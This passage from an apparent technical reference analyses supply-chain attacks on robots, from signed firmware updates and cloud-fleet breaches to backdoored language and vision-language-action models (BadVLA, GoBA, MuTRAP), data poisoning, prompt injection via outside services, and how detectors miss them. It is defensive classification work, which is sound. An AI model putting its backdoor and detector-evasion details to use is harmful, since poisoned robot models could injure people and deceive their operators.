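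A robot company can answer the question by checking its own machines against the list of bad versions. LiteLLM deserves particular attention because some robots get their plans from a language model in the cloud. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises anyone who ran a bad version to treat every secret that version could reach as exposed and replace it. At a robot maker, those secrets could include the key that signs updates for the whole fleet.

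### How a signed update works

A remote update passes through several hands before a robot installs it:

1. Programmers change the source code, and a build server turns it into a finished file.
2. A signing service signs that file with the maker's secret key.
3. The maker puts the file and the signature on a download server and chooses which robots should get them.
4. Each robot downloads both and installs the file if the signature is valid.
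5. The robot restarts and reports its new version number.

The signature protects the file only after step 2, so the consequences of a break-in depend on where it happens.

| What the attacker controls | Result on a robot that checks signatures properly |
|---|---|
| The download server | The robot rejects an altered file. The attacker can still withhold updates, or send an old signed version with a known flaw if the robot accepts older versions. |
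| The build server | The maker signs the altered file, and the robot installs it. |
| The signing service | The attacker gets a valid signature for any file, and the robot installs it. |
| A stolen copy of the signing key | The attacker can sign files anywhere, even after losing access to the maker's network. |

The SolarWinds attackers were in the second position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the company's stored source code was clean and that the update some 18,000 customers installed carried the company's signature. Neither reading the source code nor checking the signature would have revealed the attack. The most direct way to detect such an attack is to rebuild the program on a separate machine and compare the result with the released file.

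If an attacker has stolen the signing key, the maker must also get every robot to stop trusting that key. The maker normally does this with another update, which the robots must be able to distinguish from the attacker's. Makers therefore need a second, separately stored key or some other way to replace the first one. Otherwise, someone may have to visit each robot.

### Weak checks on the robot

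A software signature is useful only if the device checks whose it is. In November 2020, attackers exploited the lack of this check in VeraPort, a South Korean program that installs required security software. ENISA reports that VeraPort checked whether a download had a valid signature but not who had issued the certificate. The attackers took over a website that supported VeraPort and used it to deliver signed malware.

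Some robots don't check signatures at all. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found this problem in two of the three consumer robots they examined. The Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, protected its firmware only with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum detects accidental damage during a download, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. The HOBOT S7 Pro, which cleans windows, accepted test data through its update service without verifying a signature. The researchers did not install harmful firmware on it.

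CVE-2026-1442 describes a similar gap in Unitree's robots, which cannot verify where firmware comes from. An attacker would still need a way to deliver an altered file, such as control of the download server or access to the robot. Firmware verification should make a break-in at the download server harmless, but these robots would not stop the altered file. The flaw's origin is best recorded as presumed unintended and its use as unknown.

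An attacker can use a weak update channel to deliver an altered AI model as easily as altered firmware. The security company VicOne warns in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* that a robot with a poisoned model would produce normal-looking traffic and clean logs, because standard monitoring tools don't inspect a model's weights. The scenario is hypothetical, and VicOne has a commercial interest in the problem.

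### Recording an update attack

ENISA lists updates under "processes", an entry that appears in only three of its 24 incident tables. This understates how often attackers used them. In four other cases, the attackers also worked through an update system:

- At Able, a Mongolian software company, they appear to have compromised the system that delivered updates to all customers.
- At BigNox, which makes a program for running Android apps on a computer, they delivered malware in place of updates.
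- At ClickStudios, they redirected update requests from the password manager Passwordstate to a malicious download.
- At Kaseya, they sent their code to customers in an update.

ENISA entered only "code" for the first three and "pre-existing software" for Kaseya. Adding "processes" to all four would raise its total from 3 to 7 of 24, or from 12.5 to 29 percent. For robots, recording both "code" and "processes" is better when an attacker sends out an altered update. The maker can use "code" as a prompt to look for malicious changes in the software and "processes" as a prompt to find out who could build, sign or release a file.

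### Verkada

An attacker who controls a vendor's cloud service may not need an update. The closest precedent for a robot fleet is the March 2021 breach of Verkada, which runs security cameras through the cloud for more than 5,000 customers. Attackers got into one of its servers and obtained login details with extensive privileges. ENISA reports that this gave them access to video and images from more than 150,000 cameras in places such as schools, jails, hospitals and Tesla factories. A group of politically motivated hackers claimed responsibility.

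| Part of the scheme | Verkada |
|---|---|
| Technique against supplier | Open-source intelligence |
| Supplier asset | Configurations, data |
| Technique against customer | Trusted relationship |
| Customer asset | Data |

The first entry rests on an allegation that the attackers had found the login details on the internet, so an analyst should mark it as suspected. The third entry is much firmer, because the customers had connected their cameras to Verkada's service and trusted the company's access. The attackers used that access, so they didn't have to infect any cameras or break into 5,000 separate networks.

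The Verkada attackers could reach 150,000 cameras, but this figure does not show how many they watched. Analysts should make the same distinction when counting robots affected by an attack. Like Verkada, a vendor that runs a robot cloud can see through every customer's cameras. It can often send movement commands too, so a similar break-in could do physical harm.

### One lawnmower and 267 others

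Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a comparable weakness in a real robot fleet. The Hookii Neomow is a robotic lawnmower that runs ROS 2 and reports to a cloud service. The researchers got into one mower over its local network, through a maintenance service that required no login. On the mower they found credentials for Hookii's message server, and the whole fleet used the same ones. The server also still had its default administrator login.

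From there the researchers could see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. They don't report moving anyone else's mower. Their own mower sent its location every 30 seconds over an unencrypted connection and stored detailed 3D maps of the property.

The attack started, unusually, at a customer's robot, moved up to the supplier and could then have reached every other customer. ENISA's test doesn't depend on where the attacker started, so this route doesn't rule the attack out. If a criminal had done it, the criminal's own mower would not count as a victim, and the row would read "exploiting configuration vulnerability", "configurations", "trusted relationship" and "data".

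For now, the origin is a presumed unintended flaw and the use is "only demonstrated by researchers". That could change because, according to the server's records, at least one outside client had downloaded 725 megabytes over 49 days. The client could have been a legitimate service, such as one that Hookii uses for analysis, or an intruder, and only Hookii is likely to know which.

The study has some limits as evidence because most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, the AI hacking tool they used, and because they rated the severity of the 38 flaws themselves. Their interest in promoting CAI matters more for their claims about its speed than for the finding of shared credentials, which Hookii could easily disprove if it were wrong.

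A robot maker's cloud may depend on another supplier. The HOBOT window cleaner uses the Gizwits platform, which also serves other brands. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues once used HOBOT's credentials to retrieve technical details of another company's air conditioner, but could not repeat the result. If the result was genuine, a weakness in the shared platform could connect products whose makers have no dealings with each other.

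### Humanoids that send data to outside servers

A cloud connection can also expose an owner's data without any break-in. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1 and monitored its network traffic. The robot stayed connected to outside servers and sent them audio, visual, spatial and motor data without notifying the owner or asking for explicit consent.

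Mayoral-Vilches calls the robot a "trojan horse" for taking data out of a building. The robot's network traffic shows that data left it, but not who read them or why. The manufacturer, Unitree, might use the data to diagnose faults, train its models or spy on customers. The origin is therefore classified as "the supplier itself" and the use against customers as "unknown". ENISA's test excludes the case because nobody attacked Unitree.

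If a criminal broke into the servers that receive these data, the supplier asset and the customer asset would both be "data". An analyst should also check whether those servers can send anything back to the robots, because an intruder could steer them only through servers that deliver commands, updates or the output of an AI model.

### Interception is not a compromise of the provider

Suppose a vacuum robot sends a description of the room to a language model in the cloud to get its next instruction. The model returns a safe one, but an attacker on the home network changes it on the way back, and the robot drives towards the stairs. This is not an attack on a supplier, because the attacker tampered with the connection and left the provider's servers, software and keys unchanged, even though the bad instruction appears to the owner to come from the cloud.

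*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) distinguishes these possibilities in a threat model for a ground robot that gets its plans from a cloud language model. One attacker can read and change network traffic. Another controls an outside service that supplies information to the robot's planning system. For example, the cloud model may consult that service while preparing its answer and follow malicious instructions hidden in the results. The paper analyses a design and does not test it experimentally, but the distinction applies to any robot that gets instructions from a remote model.

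| What happened | Was the provider attacked? | Who else is at risk? | ENISA's 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker on the robot's network changes the model's answers | No | Other devices on that network | Fails |
| An attacker breaks into the provider and changes the answers there | Yes | Potentially every customer | Passes |
| An attacker steals the provider's certificate and uses it to intercept traffic | Yes | Customers whose traffic the attacker can reach | Passes |
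| The model follows instructions hidden on an outside website | No | Customers whose requests lead the model to that site | Fails, unless someone broke into the site |

The attack on Mimecast is a precedent for the third row. Mimecast provides email security, and its customers connect to it to use their Microsoft 365 accounts. In January 2021, investigators discovered that attackers had obtained a certificate that Mimecast had issued for those connections. According to ENISA, the certificate let them intercept the traffic and get into the accounts. ENISA classifies the case as "Unknown", "data", "trusted relationship" and "data". The interception was part of the second attack, on Mimecast's customers. The case counts as a supply-chain attack because the first attack was on Mimecast itself.

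To tell the cases apart, an investigator can compare the provider's record of a conversation with the robot's. If the provider recorded a different answer from the one the robot received, someone changed it between the provider and the robot. If the answers match, the investigator can then compare the questions, because an attacker could have altered the robot's request so that the provider correctly answered the wrong question. If both match, the cause is probably at the provider, in the model itself or in something the model read.

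The distinction also determines who has to act. After an interception, the owner should secure the network, and the robot maker should make the robot encrypt its traffic and check the provider's certificate. After a break-in at the provider, encryption would not protect the robot, because the attacker's answer would arrive over the encrypted connection.

### A break-in at the warehouse's update service

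In this invented case, an attacker emails an engineer at the robot maker, pretends to be from the company that rents servers to the maker, and obtains a login for the build server. The attacker adds a hidden program to the next navigation update. The maker signs and releases the update, and all 40 robots at the warehouse install it. The program copies video from every robot, and on six of them it also switches off the speed limit near people.

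| Part of the scheme | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique against supplier | Social engineering |
| Supplier asset | Processes, code |
| Technique against customer | Trusted relationship, malware infection |
| Customer asset | Data, software |
| Origin | Break-in at the supplier |
| Use | Yes |

The server company doesn't need its own row because the attacker only impersonated it. If the attacker had broken into the company to reach the build server, the analyst would add a row with the server company as supplier and the robot maker as customer.

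If the attacker had reached only the download server and the robots checked signatures properly, all 40 would have rejected the altered file. The attacker would still have broken into the supplier, but the attack on the warehouse would have failed, and the analyst should record that attack as attempted.

In the case as described, one row is enough for the classification but not for the clean-up. The warehouse needs a separate entry for each robot, linked to the same event at the supplier:

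```
SUPPLIER EVENT 1: robot maker releases an altered update

  Robot 01   installed 22:04   video copied
  Robot 02   installed 22:04   video copied, speed limit off
  Robot 03   installed 22:05   video copied
  ...
  Robot 17   installed 07:10   video copied, speed limit off
  ...
  Robot 40   installed 22:31   video copied

Total: 1 supplier event, 1 customer, 40 robots
```

These numbers measure different things, and mixing them up would distort any statistics. The break-in would make up 4 percent of ENISA's list if it were added as one incident (1 of 25), but 62.5 percent if it were added as 40 incidents (40 of 64), which would make "social engineering" look like the most common way into a supplier. If the maker had 24 other customers whose 960 robots also installed the update, there would still be one supplier event, now with 25 customers and 1,000 robots.

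The list of robots also includes details that a single row would leave out. Robot 17 was switched off overnight and installed the update when staff started it at 07:10. If the maker had discovered the break-in at midnight and the warehouse had checked only the robots running then, staff could have put robot 17 to work the next morning with its speed limit off.

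## Classifying backdoors in AI models

Investigators usually have no clean version of an AI model to compare a suspect file with, because training the model again from the same data is expensive and rarely gives exactly the same weights. After the tampered navigation update, by contrast, an investigator could rebuild the program from clean source code and see what the attacker had added.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

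| Route | What the attacker changes | What a check of the main model would find |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the examples, so that the trigger always goes with the attacker's chosen action | The backdoor, if the check includes the trigger |
| Altered weights | The training process or the finished model | The same |
| Malicious adapter | A small file that the customer loads on top of a clean model | Nothing |
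| Malicious module | Another model or program that works alongside the main one | Nothing |

The first route may need very little bad data. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues studied it in software agents, which are AI models that browse websites and operate other programs. They trained a model on about 4,000 examples of customer-service work, some of them poisoned to make it leak private data when a trigger appeared. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned examples and worked about 1 percent of the time with 80, but it worked 97 percent of the time with 100, or 2.5 percent of the data.

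The attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often record a strong model carrying out tasks and then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the web pages and tools that the strong model used, so the strong model itself produced recordings of the bad behaviour. The cheaper model then leaked data in 100 percent of customer-service tests and 92 percent of web tests, up from 17 and 41 percent before training. The equivalent attack on a robot would be to tamper with the place where the integrator makes its recordings, but the study did not involve robots.

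Acceptance tests on everyday tasks miss a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear, and the backdoored model may get better results than a clean one. *BEAT* (2025), a study of visual backdoors, assumes that users download the backdoored model because it does well on standard tasks. In one of the customer-service tests by Boisvert and colleagues, training on partly poisoned data raised the share of completed tasks from 23 to 44 percent, so a buyer comparing the two versions would have chosen the one with the backdoor.

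Researchers report both a backdoored model's clean-task performance, which is how well it works without the trigger, and its attack success rate. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Neither measure means much alone. For example, if the attacker wanted a left turn, a robot that turned left at every command would have a perfect attack success rate, but its users would notice the fault.

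### Robots that take commands from a language model

In many robots, a language model turns the user's words into a plan or a command, and ordinary software carries it out. A backdoor in the language model affects the robot only if no step between the model and the robot's actions blocks or corrects the bad output.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (*From Prompt to Physical Action*, 2026) tested where the poison has to be placed in the training examples for a backdoor to work. In their ROS 2 system, the language model answers an instruction with a fixed-format command that gives a speed, a turning rate and a duration. Another program passes those numbers to the wheels. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for four open language models on about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones, then tried them in a simple simulator and on a small robot car. The backdoor was meant to make the car turn left whenever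 the instruction contained a certain phrase.

The first attack poisoned the free-text reasoning that the model writes before the command. The trigger changed this text as intended, but the system then prompted the model separately for the structured command. The model based that command on the user's instruction, so the car drove where the user had told it to.

Next they poisoned the structured commands. The poisoned commands were in the right format, so the next program accepted them and the car turned left. The attack success rate averaged 83 percent, clean-task performance stayed above 93 percent, and the car still responded in under a second.

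Poisoned reasoning could still be harmful. It failed here because the system produced the command in a separate step, but a robot that built its commands from the written reasoning might well have acted on it. The 83 percent figure is hard to judge because Xie and Wei-Kocsis do not give the number of trials.

A backdoor can also sit in a soft prompt, which is even smaller than an adapter. A soft prompt is a short series of trained numbers that the robot sends to the language model along with the user's words, to adapt the model's answers to one kind of task. The model can stay unchanged on a central server. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025; accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026) put a backdoor in the soft prompt of a household robot's planner, so that certain words in a request would add harmful steps to the plan. Across seven language models, the attack success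 rate was 97.3 to 100 percent and clean accuracy was 99.4 to 100 percent.

Both figures measure less than their names suggest. The attack success rate is the share of intended harmful steps that appear in the written plan, so a plan with two of three steps scores 67 percent, even if the missing step is the one that would hurt somebody. Clean accuracy measures only whether ordinary plans are free of harmful steps, so a useless plan can pass.

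Al Nahian and colleagues tested whether the plans worked by running six household tasks in a simulator with five of the models. Average success was 37 to 69 percent without the backdoor and 45 to 71 percent with it, but success on single tasks sometimes changed greatly. With Llama-2-7B, it fell from 97 to 62 percent for using a computer and rose from 5 to 51 percent for watching television. Someone with both versions of a model might notice such changes, but a buyer normally has only one.

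The experiment also shows how a careless attacker could get caught. When the researchers trained a planner with ten triggers picked by hand, other words set off the harmful plan in up to 72 percent of tests, so ordinary use would soon have exposed the backdoor. Triggers chosen by an optimisation method cut that rate to 2.5 percent.

The team demonstrated one harmful plan on a real robot arm, using toy props. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan but gives no success rate. The TrojanRobot experiment included more extensive physical tests, with a UR3e robot arm, 18 task instructions and four vision-language models. It used the fourth route in the table, with a backdoor in a vision module of the kind an integrator might get from a third party. The trigger was something the camera could see. Because the module passed misleading output to the rest of the system, checking the planning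 language model would not have revealed the problem. The researchers installed the module themselves, so the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could persuade an integrator to do so.

### Models that move the arm directly

A vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot without a written plan or command that another program could check. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who trains the model for a customer, as a paid service might. The attacker first trains the part that processes images, so that adding the trigger to a picture greatly changes the internal values it produces. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on examples without the trigger. The rest never learns to handle the values the trigger produces, so when the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course and fails.

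All the tests took place in simulators. Across three triggers (a block of pixels, a mug and a stick), backdoored versions of the open model OpenVLA completed 93 to 100 percent of clean tasks, compared with 95 to 98 percent for the originals. The attack success rate was 91.5 to 100 percent. A second model, SpatialVLA, gave similar results on three tasks, but its success rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests there may have been as few as ten trials for each.

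"Attack success" in this study means that the robot fails at its task. The formula also lowers the score if the backdoor harms normal performance:

```
attack success = (1 - T / T0) x (C / C0), at most 100%

T  = tasks completed with the trigger, backdoored model
C  = tasks completed without it, backdoored model
T0, C0 = the same for the original model

Example: T = 0, C = 95.0, T0 = 96.7, C0 = 96.7
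         (1 - 0) x (95.0 / 96.7) = 98.2%
```

In this example, the robot failed every time the trigger was present. The score is below 100 percent only because the backdoored model was slightly worse at its normal work.

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack that tries to make a robot do something specific, which is harder than making it fail. The attacker only contributes training recordings, in which a physical object appears together with movements towards the attacker's goal. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the model while the robot is running. Someone only has to put the object where the camera can see it.

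Failure First's *GoBA*, a summary of the paper, gives the attack a 97 percent success rate. Another team later reproduced the attack while building a detector called TMT. *TMT* (2026) reports that the backdoored model completed the user's task in only 0.4 percent of triggered trials. This supports the claim that the trigger works, although a robot that fails to complete the user's task has not necessarily completed the attacker's.

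*AttackVLA* (2025) presents another targeted backdoor. When a particular object and phrase occur together, the robot performs a long sequence of movements that the attacker chose in advance. *AttackVLA* argues that backdoors suit this purpose better than attacks that only manipulate a finished model's inputs, because a backdoor can teach the model actions beyond its original abilities.

| Experiment | Tested on | What counted as success | Attack success rate | Clean-task performance |
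|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Wei-Kocsis | Simulator and robot car, four language models | Left turn against the user's instruction | 83% on average | Over 93% correct actions |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Written plans from seven language models | Harmful steps in the plan | 97.3–100% | 99.4–100% free of harmful steps |
| Zhou, Tie and colleagues | Simulator, OpenVLA | Failure at the user's task | 91.5–100% | 93.3–100% of tasks completed |

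The robot car has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but this doesn't necessarily mean it is the safest system, because the criteria for a successful attack differed. An attack on the car had to cause one particular wrong movement, while an attack on a VLA only had to make it fail and an attack on a planner only had to make it produce certain text.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

The evidence so far suggests that integrators usually won't remove a backdoor from a downloaded model by training it on their own clean recordings.

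Boisvert and colleagues trained software agents that already had a backdoor on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90 percent in customer-service tests and at 100 percent in web tests, while normal performance improved at first. The starting models had learned from heavily poisoned data (50 and 25 percent), so their backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove. But a model with only 5 percent poisoned data also kept its backdoor, even after a different kind of training that rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Its task completion rate rose from 35 to 45 percent, and its attack success rate stayed at almost 100 percent.

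The best evidence for VLAs comes from Zhou, Tie and colleagues. They put a backdoor into a model trained on one group of tasks, then fine-tuned it on clean examples of three other groups, and repeated this from each of four starting points. The attack success rate afterwards averaged 90.6 to 97.9 percent. The lowest single result, 71.2 percent, reflects a drop in performance on clean tasks, which the formula for attack success also includes. The model completed 70.0 percent of clean tasks in that group, compared with 98.3 percent for the original, and 70.0 divided by 98.3 is 71.2 percent. The triggered robot still failed every time. All twelve results on new tasks fit a triggered success rate of zero, so there is no sign that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor.

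The likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger. Training changes the weights to correct mistakes on the examples it uses, and the backdoor causes no mistakes on those.

Adding the trigger to the training examples can largely restore a backdoored model's normal behavior. *TMT* describes training such a model on the same scenes with and without the trigger, to act in both cases as it normally did without it. Success at the user's task in triggered trials rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 percent for three different backdoors, and performance without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. An integrator could use this method after an incident that revealed the trigger, but before then defenders would not know what to add to the images.

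These experiments cover a few models, mostly in simulation, and longer or more varied training might do better. An integrator should still treat fine-tuning only as a way to adapt a model and not assume that it improves security.

### What detectors catch and miss

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the robot's plans and commands, or inside the model while it runs.

Checking the training data is the earliest chance to catch a backdoor, but Boisvert and colleagues found that four AI filters caught at most 8 percent of directly poisoned examples. One of them also flagged 52 percent of the harmless customer-service examples, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. When the attacker had hidden instructions in web pages, a filter caught 69 percent of the poisoned examples without false alarms. It still missed about 370, and in the earlier web tests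 a backdoor had begun to work with 225 poisoned examples.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with MuTRAP, uses a second language model to judge the plans that a robot writes. Harm can be hard to spot in a long plan. For example, a robot might pour detergent into a cup early on and use the same cup for coffee many steps later. PROTEA therefore removes irrelevant objects from the scene description, records what has happened to the others, and has the judge assess one action at a time.

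The researchers inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans and tested six judges. When the judges read each whole plan at once, 90 to 96 percent of the plans they flagged were harmful, but the share of harmful plans they found ranged from 51 to 96 percent. PROTEA helped the three weaker judges find more harmful plans. For the other three, it mainly added false alarms, and the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell to between 69 and 81 percent. Those three judges treated innocent actions, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious when they saw them alone.

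The test did not use plans from a backdoored planner, so it does not show how well PROTEA would stop MuTRAP. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might do better. More fundamentally, PROTEA needs a written plan, which a VLA does not produce.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis placed a similar judge between the language model and the wheels of their robot car to block commands that did not match the user's instruction. This cut the attack success rate from 83 to about 20 percent with little effect on normal commands, but increased the delay from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. A warehouse could accept that delay before a robot sets off to fetch a box, but not when a robot has to avoid a person stepping into the aisle.

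Detectors that look inside a model can work without a plan. Boisvert and colleagues tried one on their software agents, looking for unusual activity linked to weight changes from fine-tuning. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 percent of harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The researchers had set its baseline for normal activity using examples slightly different from those it was tested on. A robot maker would easily make the same mistake, because warehouses differ and their stock changes.

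TMT (short for "token manifold" and "transition") was built for this problem in VLAs. It learns from trigger-free runs how the model represents its inputs and how those representations normally change from layer to layer. The researchers trained it on three tasks and tested it on others. DropVLA, the third backdoor in the table, makes the gripper open at the wrong moment.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs that TMT caught | False alarms on clean runs | Triggered runs that TrustVLA, a rival detector, caught |
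|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.57% | 18% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

A backdoor that simply makes the robot fail is the easiest to catch. GoBA is harder to catch because each movement looks normal and only the goal is wrong. Most of the detectors tested in *TMT* missed nearly all of GoBA's triggered runs. On a real robot arm, TMT caught every GoBA attack without a false alarm, but this test covered only two unfamiliar tasks with 30 runs each.

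If the 40 robots in a large warehouse each made 500 picks a day, a false-alarm rate of 8.57 percent would cause about 1,700 needless stops a day. On tasks that TMT had trained on, the rate for GoBA was 0.6 percent, which would cause 120. The owner would therefore have strong reason to retrain the detector whenever the work changed.

On average, TMT caught DropVLA almost six decisions after the trigger appeared, by which time the gripper might already have dropped its load. Also, half of TMT chooses which layers to watch only after the other half has caught a triggered run on a familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks with DropVLA, the half that works from the start caught 15 percent of attacks. The 73.6 percent figure therefore applies only after TMT has already caught one attack, and a warehouse facing its first should expect a lower rate.

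### No confirmed attack on a working robot

No public report appears to confirm that anyone has used a backdoored AI model to attack a working robot outside research. ENISA's 2025 report mentions attackers who placed poisoned models on hosting sites, but not that any of these models controlled a robot. TrojanRobot, MuTRAP, BadVLA, GoBA and the ROS 2 adapter therefore count as "only demonstrated by researchers".

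The lack of cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. Robots that run on these models often fail without being attacked, so an arm that slowly drifts off course looks like an ordinary failure. An owner who retrained the model or restarted the robot would have no reason to report an attack. On the other hand, an attacker who wants to stop a warehouse has easier methods, such as ransomware, which don't require training a model or placing an object in view.

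### From the data supplier to the warehouse

The warehouse's integrator fine-tuned its own model. Suppose that it had instead downloaded one that another firm had already fine-tuned for picking goods off shelves. The chain then has five parties and four links:

| Party | What it receives as a customer | What it provides as a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | — | Recordings of robot arms at work |
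| Base-model developer | The recordings | A general VLA |
| Fine-tuner | The general VLA | A model for picking goods |
| Integrator | The picking model | Working robots |
| Warehouse | The working robots | — |

The base-model developer, the fine-tuner and the integrator are each a customer in one link and a supplier in the next. If someone poisons the recordings, the developer is the first customer affected, and it then passes the backdoor to the fine-tuner in its model. The experiments on clean fine-tuning suggest that the backdoor could survive the remaining steps, in which case all three would pass it on without knowing.

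Each link that the backdoor passed through gets its own row, as in other long chains. But the hosting site gets a row only if someone attacked the site itself. If it only hosted the file, its name goes in the notes.

### A stolen account and a malicious publisher

In the first of two hypothetical cases, an attacker tricks an employee of the fine-tuner into revealing the password for the company's account on the hosting site. The attacker replaces the picking model with a backdoored copy, and the integrator downloads it. In the second case, the fine-tuner's managers order the backdoor and publish the model under the company's real name. In both cases, the warehouse's robot arms drop their boxes whenever a certain object is in view.

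The classification is this reference's own.

| Case | Supplier and customer | Technique against supplier | Supplier asset | Technique against customer | Customer asset | Origin | ENISA's 2021 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account | Fine-tuner, integrator | Social engineering | Configurations, code | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Software | Break-in at the supplier | Passes |
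| The same, next link | Integrator, warehouse | Malware infection | Software libraries | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Software | Break-in at the supplier | Passes |
| Malicious publisher | Fine-tuner, integrator | None | None | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Software | The supplier itself | Fails |
| The same, next link | Integrator, warehouse | Malware infection | Software libraries | Trusted relationship, malware infection | Software | Break-in at the supplier | Passes |

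The stolen password falls under "configurations". The replaced model is provisionally classified as "code", because ENISA's lists have no entry for model weights. For the integrator, which downloaded the model and built it into its own product, the closest match is "software libraries".

The second and fourth rows are identical because the integrator received a bad model and passed it on in both cases. An analyst who looked only at the last link could not tell a compromised publisher from a malicious one. The malicious publisher's case passes ENISA's test at this link because the publisher deceived the firm in between, as the camera maker did with its hidden password.

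If a stranger uploaded a backdoored model under a name like the fine-tuner's, the first link would also have "None" for the technique against the supplier and for the supplier asset, and its origin would be "attacker posing as a supplier". The next link would again be classified the same way.

To tell the two cases apart, an investigator can start by comparing the file that the integrator downloaded with the fine-tuner's own copy. If they differ, someone probably replaced the model after the fine-tuner finished it, and the hosting site's login records may show when and from where. These records are better evidence than what the fine-tuner says happened, because a company that planted a backdoor would have a motive to claim that someone stole its password.

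If the files match, the backdoor may have been in the model before publication, or the fine-tuner may have changed its own copy later. A dated backup held by someone else could show which happened. If the backdoor was there before publication, the investigator has to check earlier suppliers, and can test the base model with the trigger that the incident revealed. A reaction would point to the base-model developer or its data supplier, and would make the fine-tuner another victim.

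If the base model did not react to the trigger, the result would be harder to interpret. In the BadVLA experiments, models that had not yet learned a new group of tasks failed all of them even without the trigger, so adding it could not make their performance any worse. The investigator therefore has to test the base model on a task it can already do. If it performs equally well with and without the trigger, the backdoor more likely came from the fine-tuner's own staff, its training examples or an intruder on its network. The next step is to check the fine-tuner's records of who supplied each example and who started each training run.

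## Where ENISA's categories fall short for robots, and what to add

An investigator who traces a backdoored picking model to the fine-tuner may also know what triggers the backdoor, which firms passed the model on and whether anyone was hurt, but ENISA's table has no place for these facts. ENISA drew its categories from attacks on ordinary software and online services, and none of its 24 incidents has hardware as a supplier asset. Analysts who apply the categories to robots have to omit such facts or record them in the wrong place, and either choice distorts the results.

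### Injuries and damage

ENISA uses the customer asset "people" for individuals whom attackers target for their position or knowledge, so it does not cover a worker injured by a robot. Six of the 24 incident tables list people in this sense. If an analyst added six robot accidents under the same heading, the share would rise from 25 to 40 percent (12 of 30), and readers would wrongly conclude that attackers were targeting individuals more often.

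Leaving out the injury hides how serious the case was. In the hypothetical attack on the warehouse's update service, six robots lost their speed limit near people, but the entry lists the customer assets as "data, software" and would be the same if one of those robots had killed someone.

Damage to the robot itself has no entry either, because ENISA lists hardware only among the supplier's assets. Surve and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with the design of a 3D-printed drone propeller. The defect escaped visual inspection, and the propeller broke in flight, causing a crash. If a criminal did this through a propeller supplier, an analyst could fill in the first three columns, but the fourth has no category for the wrecked drone.

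A separate field for the physical effect lets the analyst record an injury without guessing at the attacker's motive. Adding "physical safety" to the customer assets in the fourth column seems simpler. However, that column mainly records what the attacker was after, although ENISA accepts that an attack may also affect some assets inadvertently. For example, someone who switches off a speed limit to embarrass the robot maker may not want to hurt anybody.

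### Model weights

Model weights fit several of ENISA's supplier asset categories. The earlier classification of the picking model used "code" for the firm that produced it and "software libraries" for the firm that downloaded it, but another analyst could reasonably choose "data" or "pre-existing software".

Suppose that an agency adds ten invented cases of tampered robot models to the 24 incidents:

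| | Supplier asset: code | Supplier asset: data |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 incidents alone | 17 of 24 (71%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| With ten models entered as code | 27 of 34 (79%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| With ten models entered as data | 17 of 34 (50%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |

Depending on how they are labelled, the same ten attacks could show that attackers were turning towards code or away from it. The label also affects what a supplier does next. A supplier who sees "code" may review the source code, which would not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

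Classifying every case the way the picking model is classified would solve the counting problem, but a reader would still need another field to see that "code" here means an AI model rather than, say, a navigation program.

### Chains with several links

Each of ENISA's tables has room for only one supplier and one customer, so it can leave out a firm from a longer chain, as happened with Kaseya. The row for the email-security company Mimecast may also omit an earlier supplier. ENISA writes that attackers compromised Mimecast through SolarWinds but adds that no concrete information confirms this. The row starts with "Unknown" and does not mention SolarWinds.

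The attacks on SolarWinds and Mimecast count as two of the 24 incidents, but they could count as one campaign if the connection between them is real. An extra row with SolarWinds as supplier and Mimecast as customer, marked as suspected, would let readers count them either way.

Leaving the middle firms out of the record hides who else may be in danger from a compromised robot model. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that one compromised model can expose many organisations that have no other connection. They argue that schemes based on the type of attack, the kind of asset or the stage of development do not show how such a compromise spreads. Their evidence on actual spread is thin, since only 23 of their 226 sources dealt with it. Naming the integrator and the fine-tuner in the warehouse's record is still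 useful, because someone can then ask both firms who else received the model.

Extra rows can also make one incident look like several. A poisoned recording that passes through four links would fill four rows, so all four need the same incident number.

### Backdoors that have not acted yet

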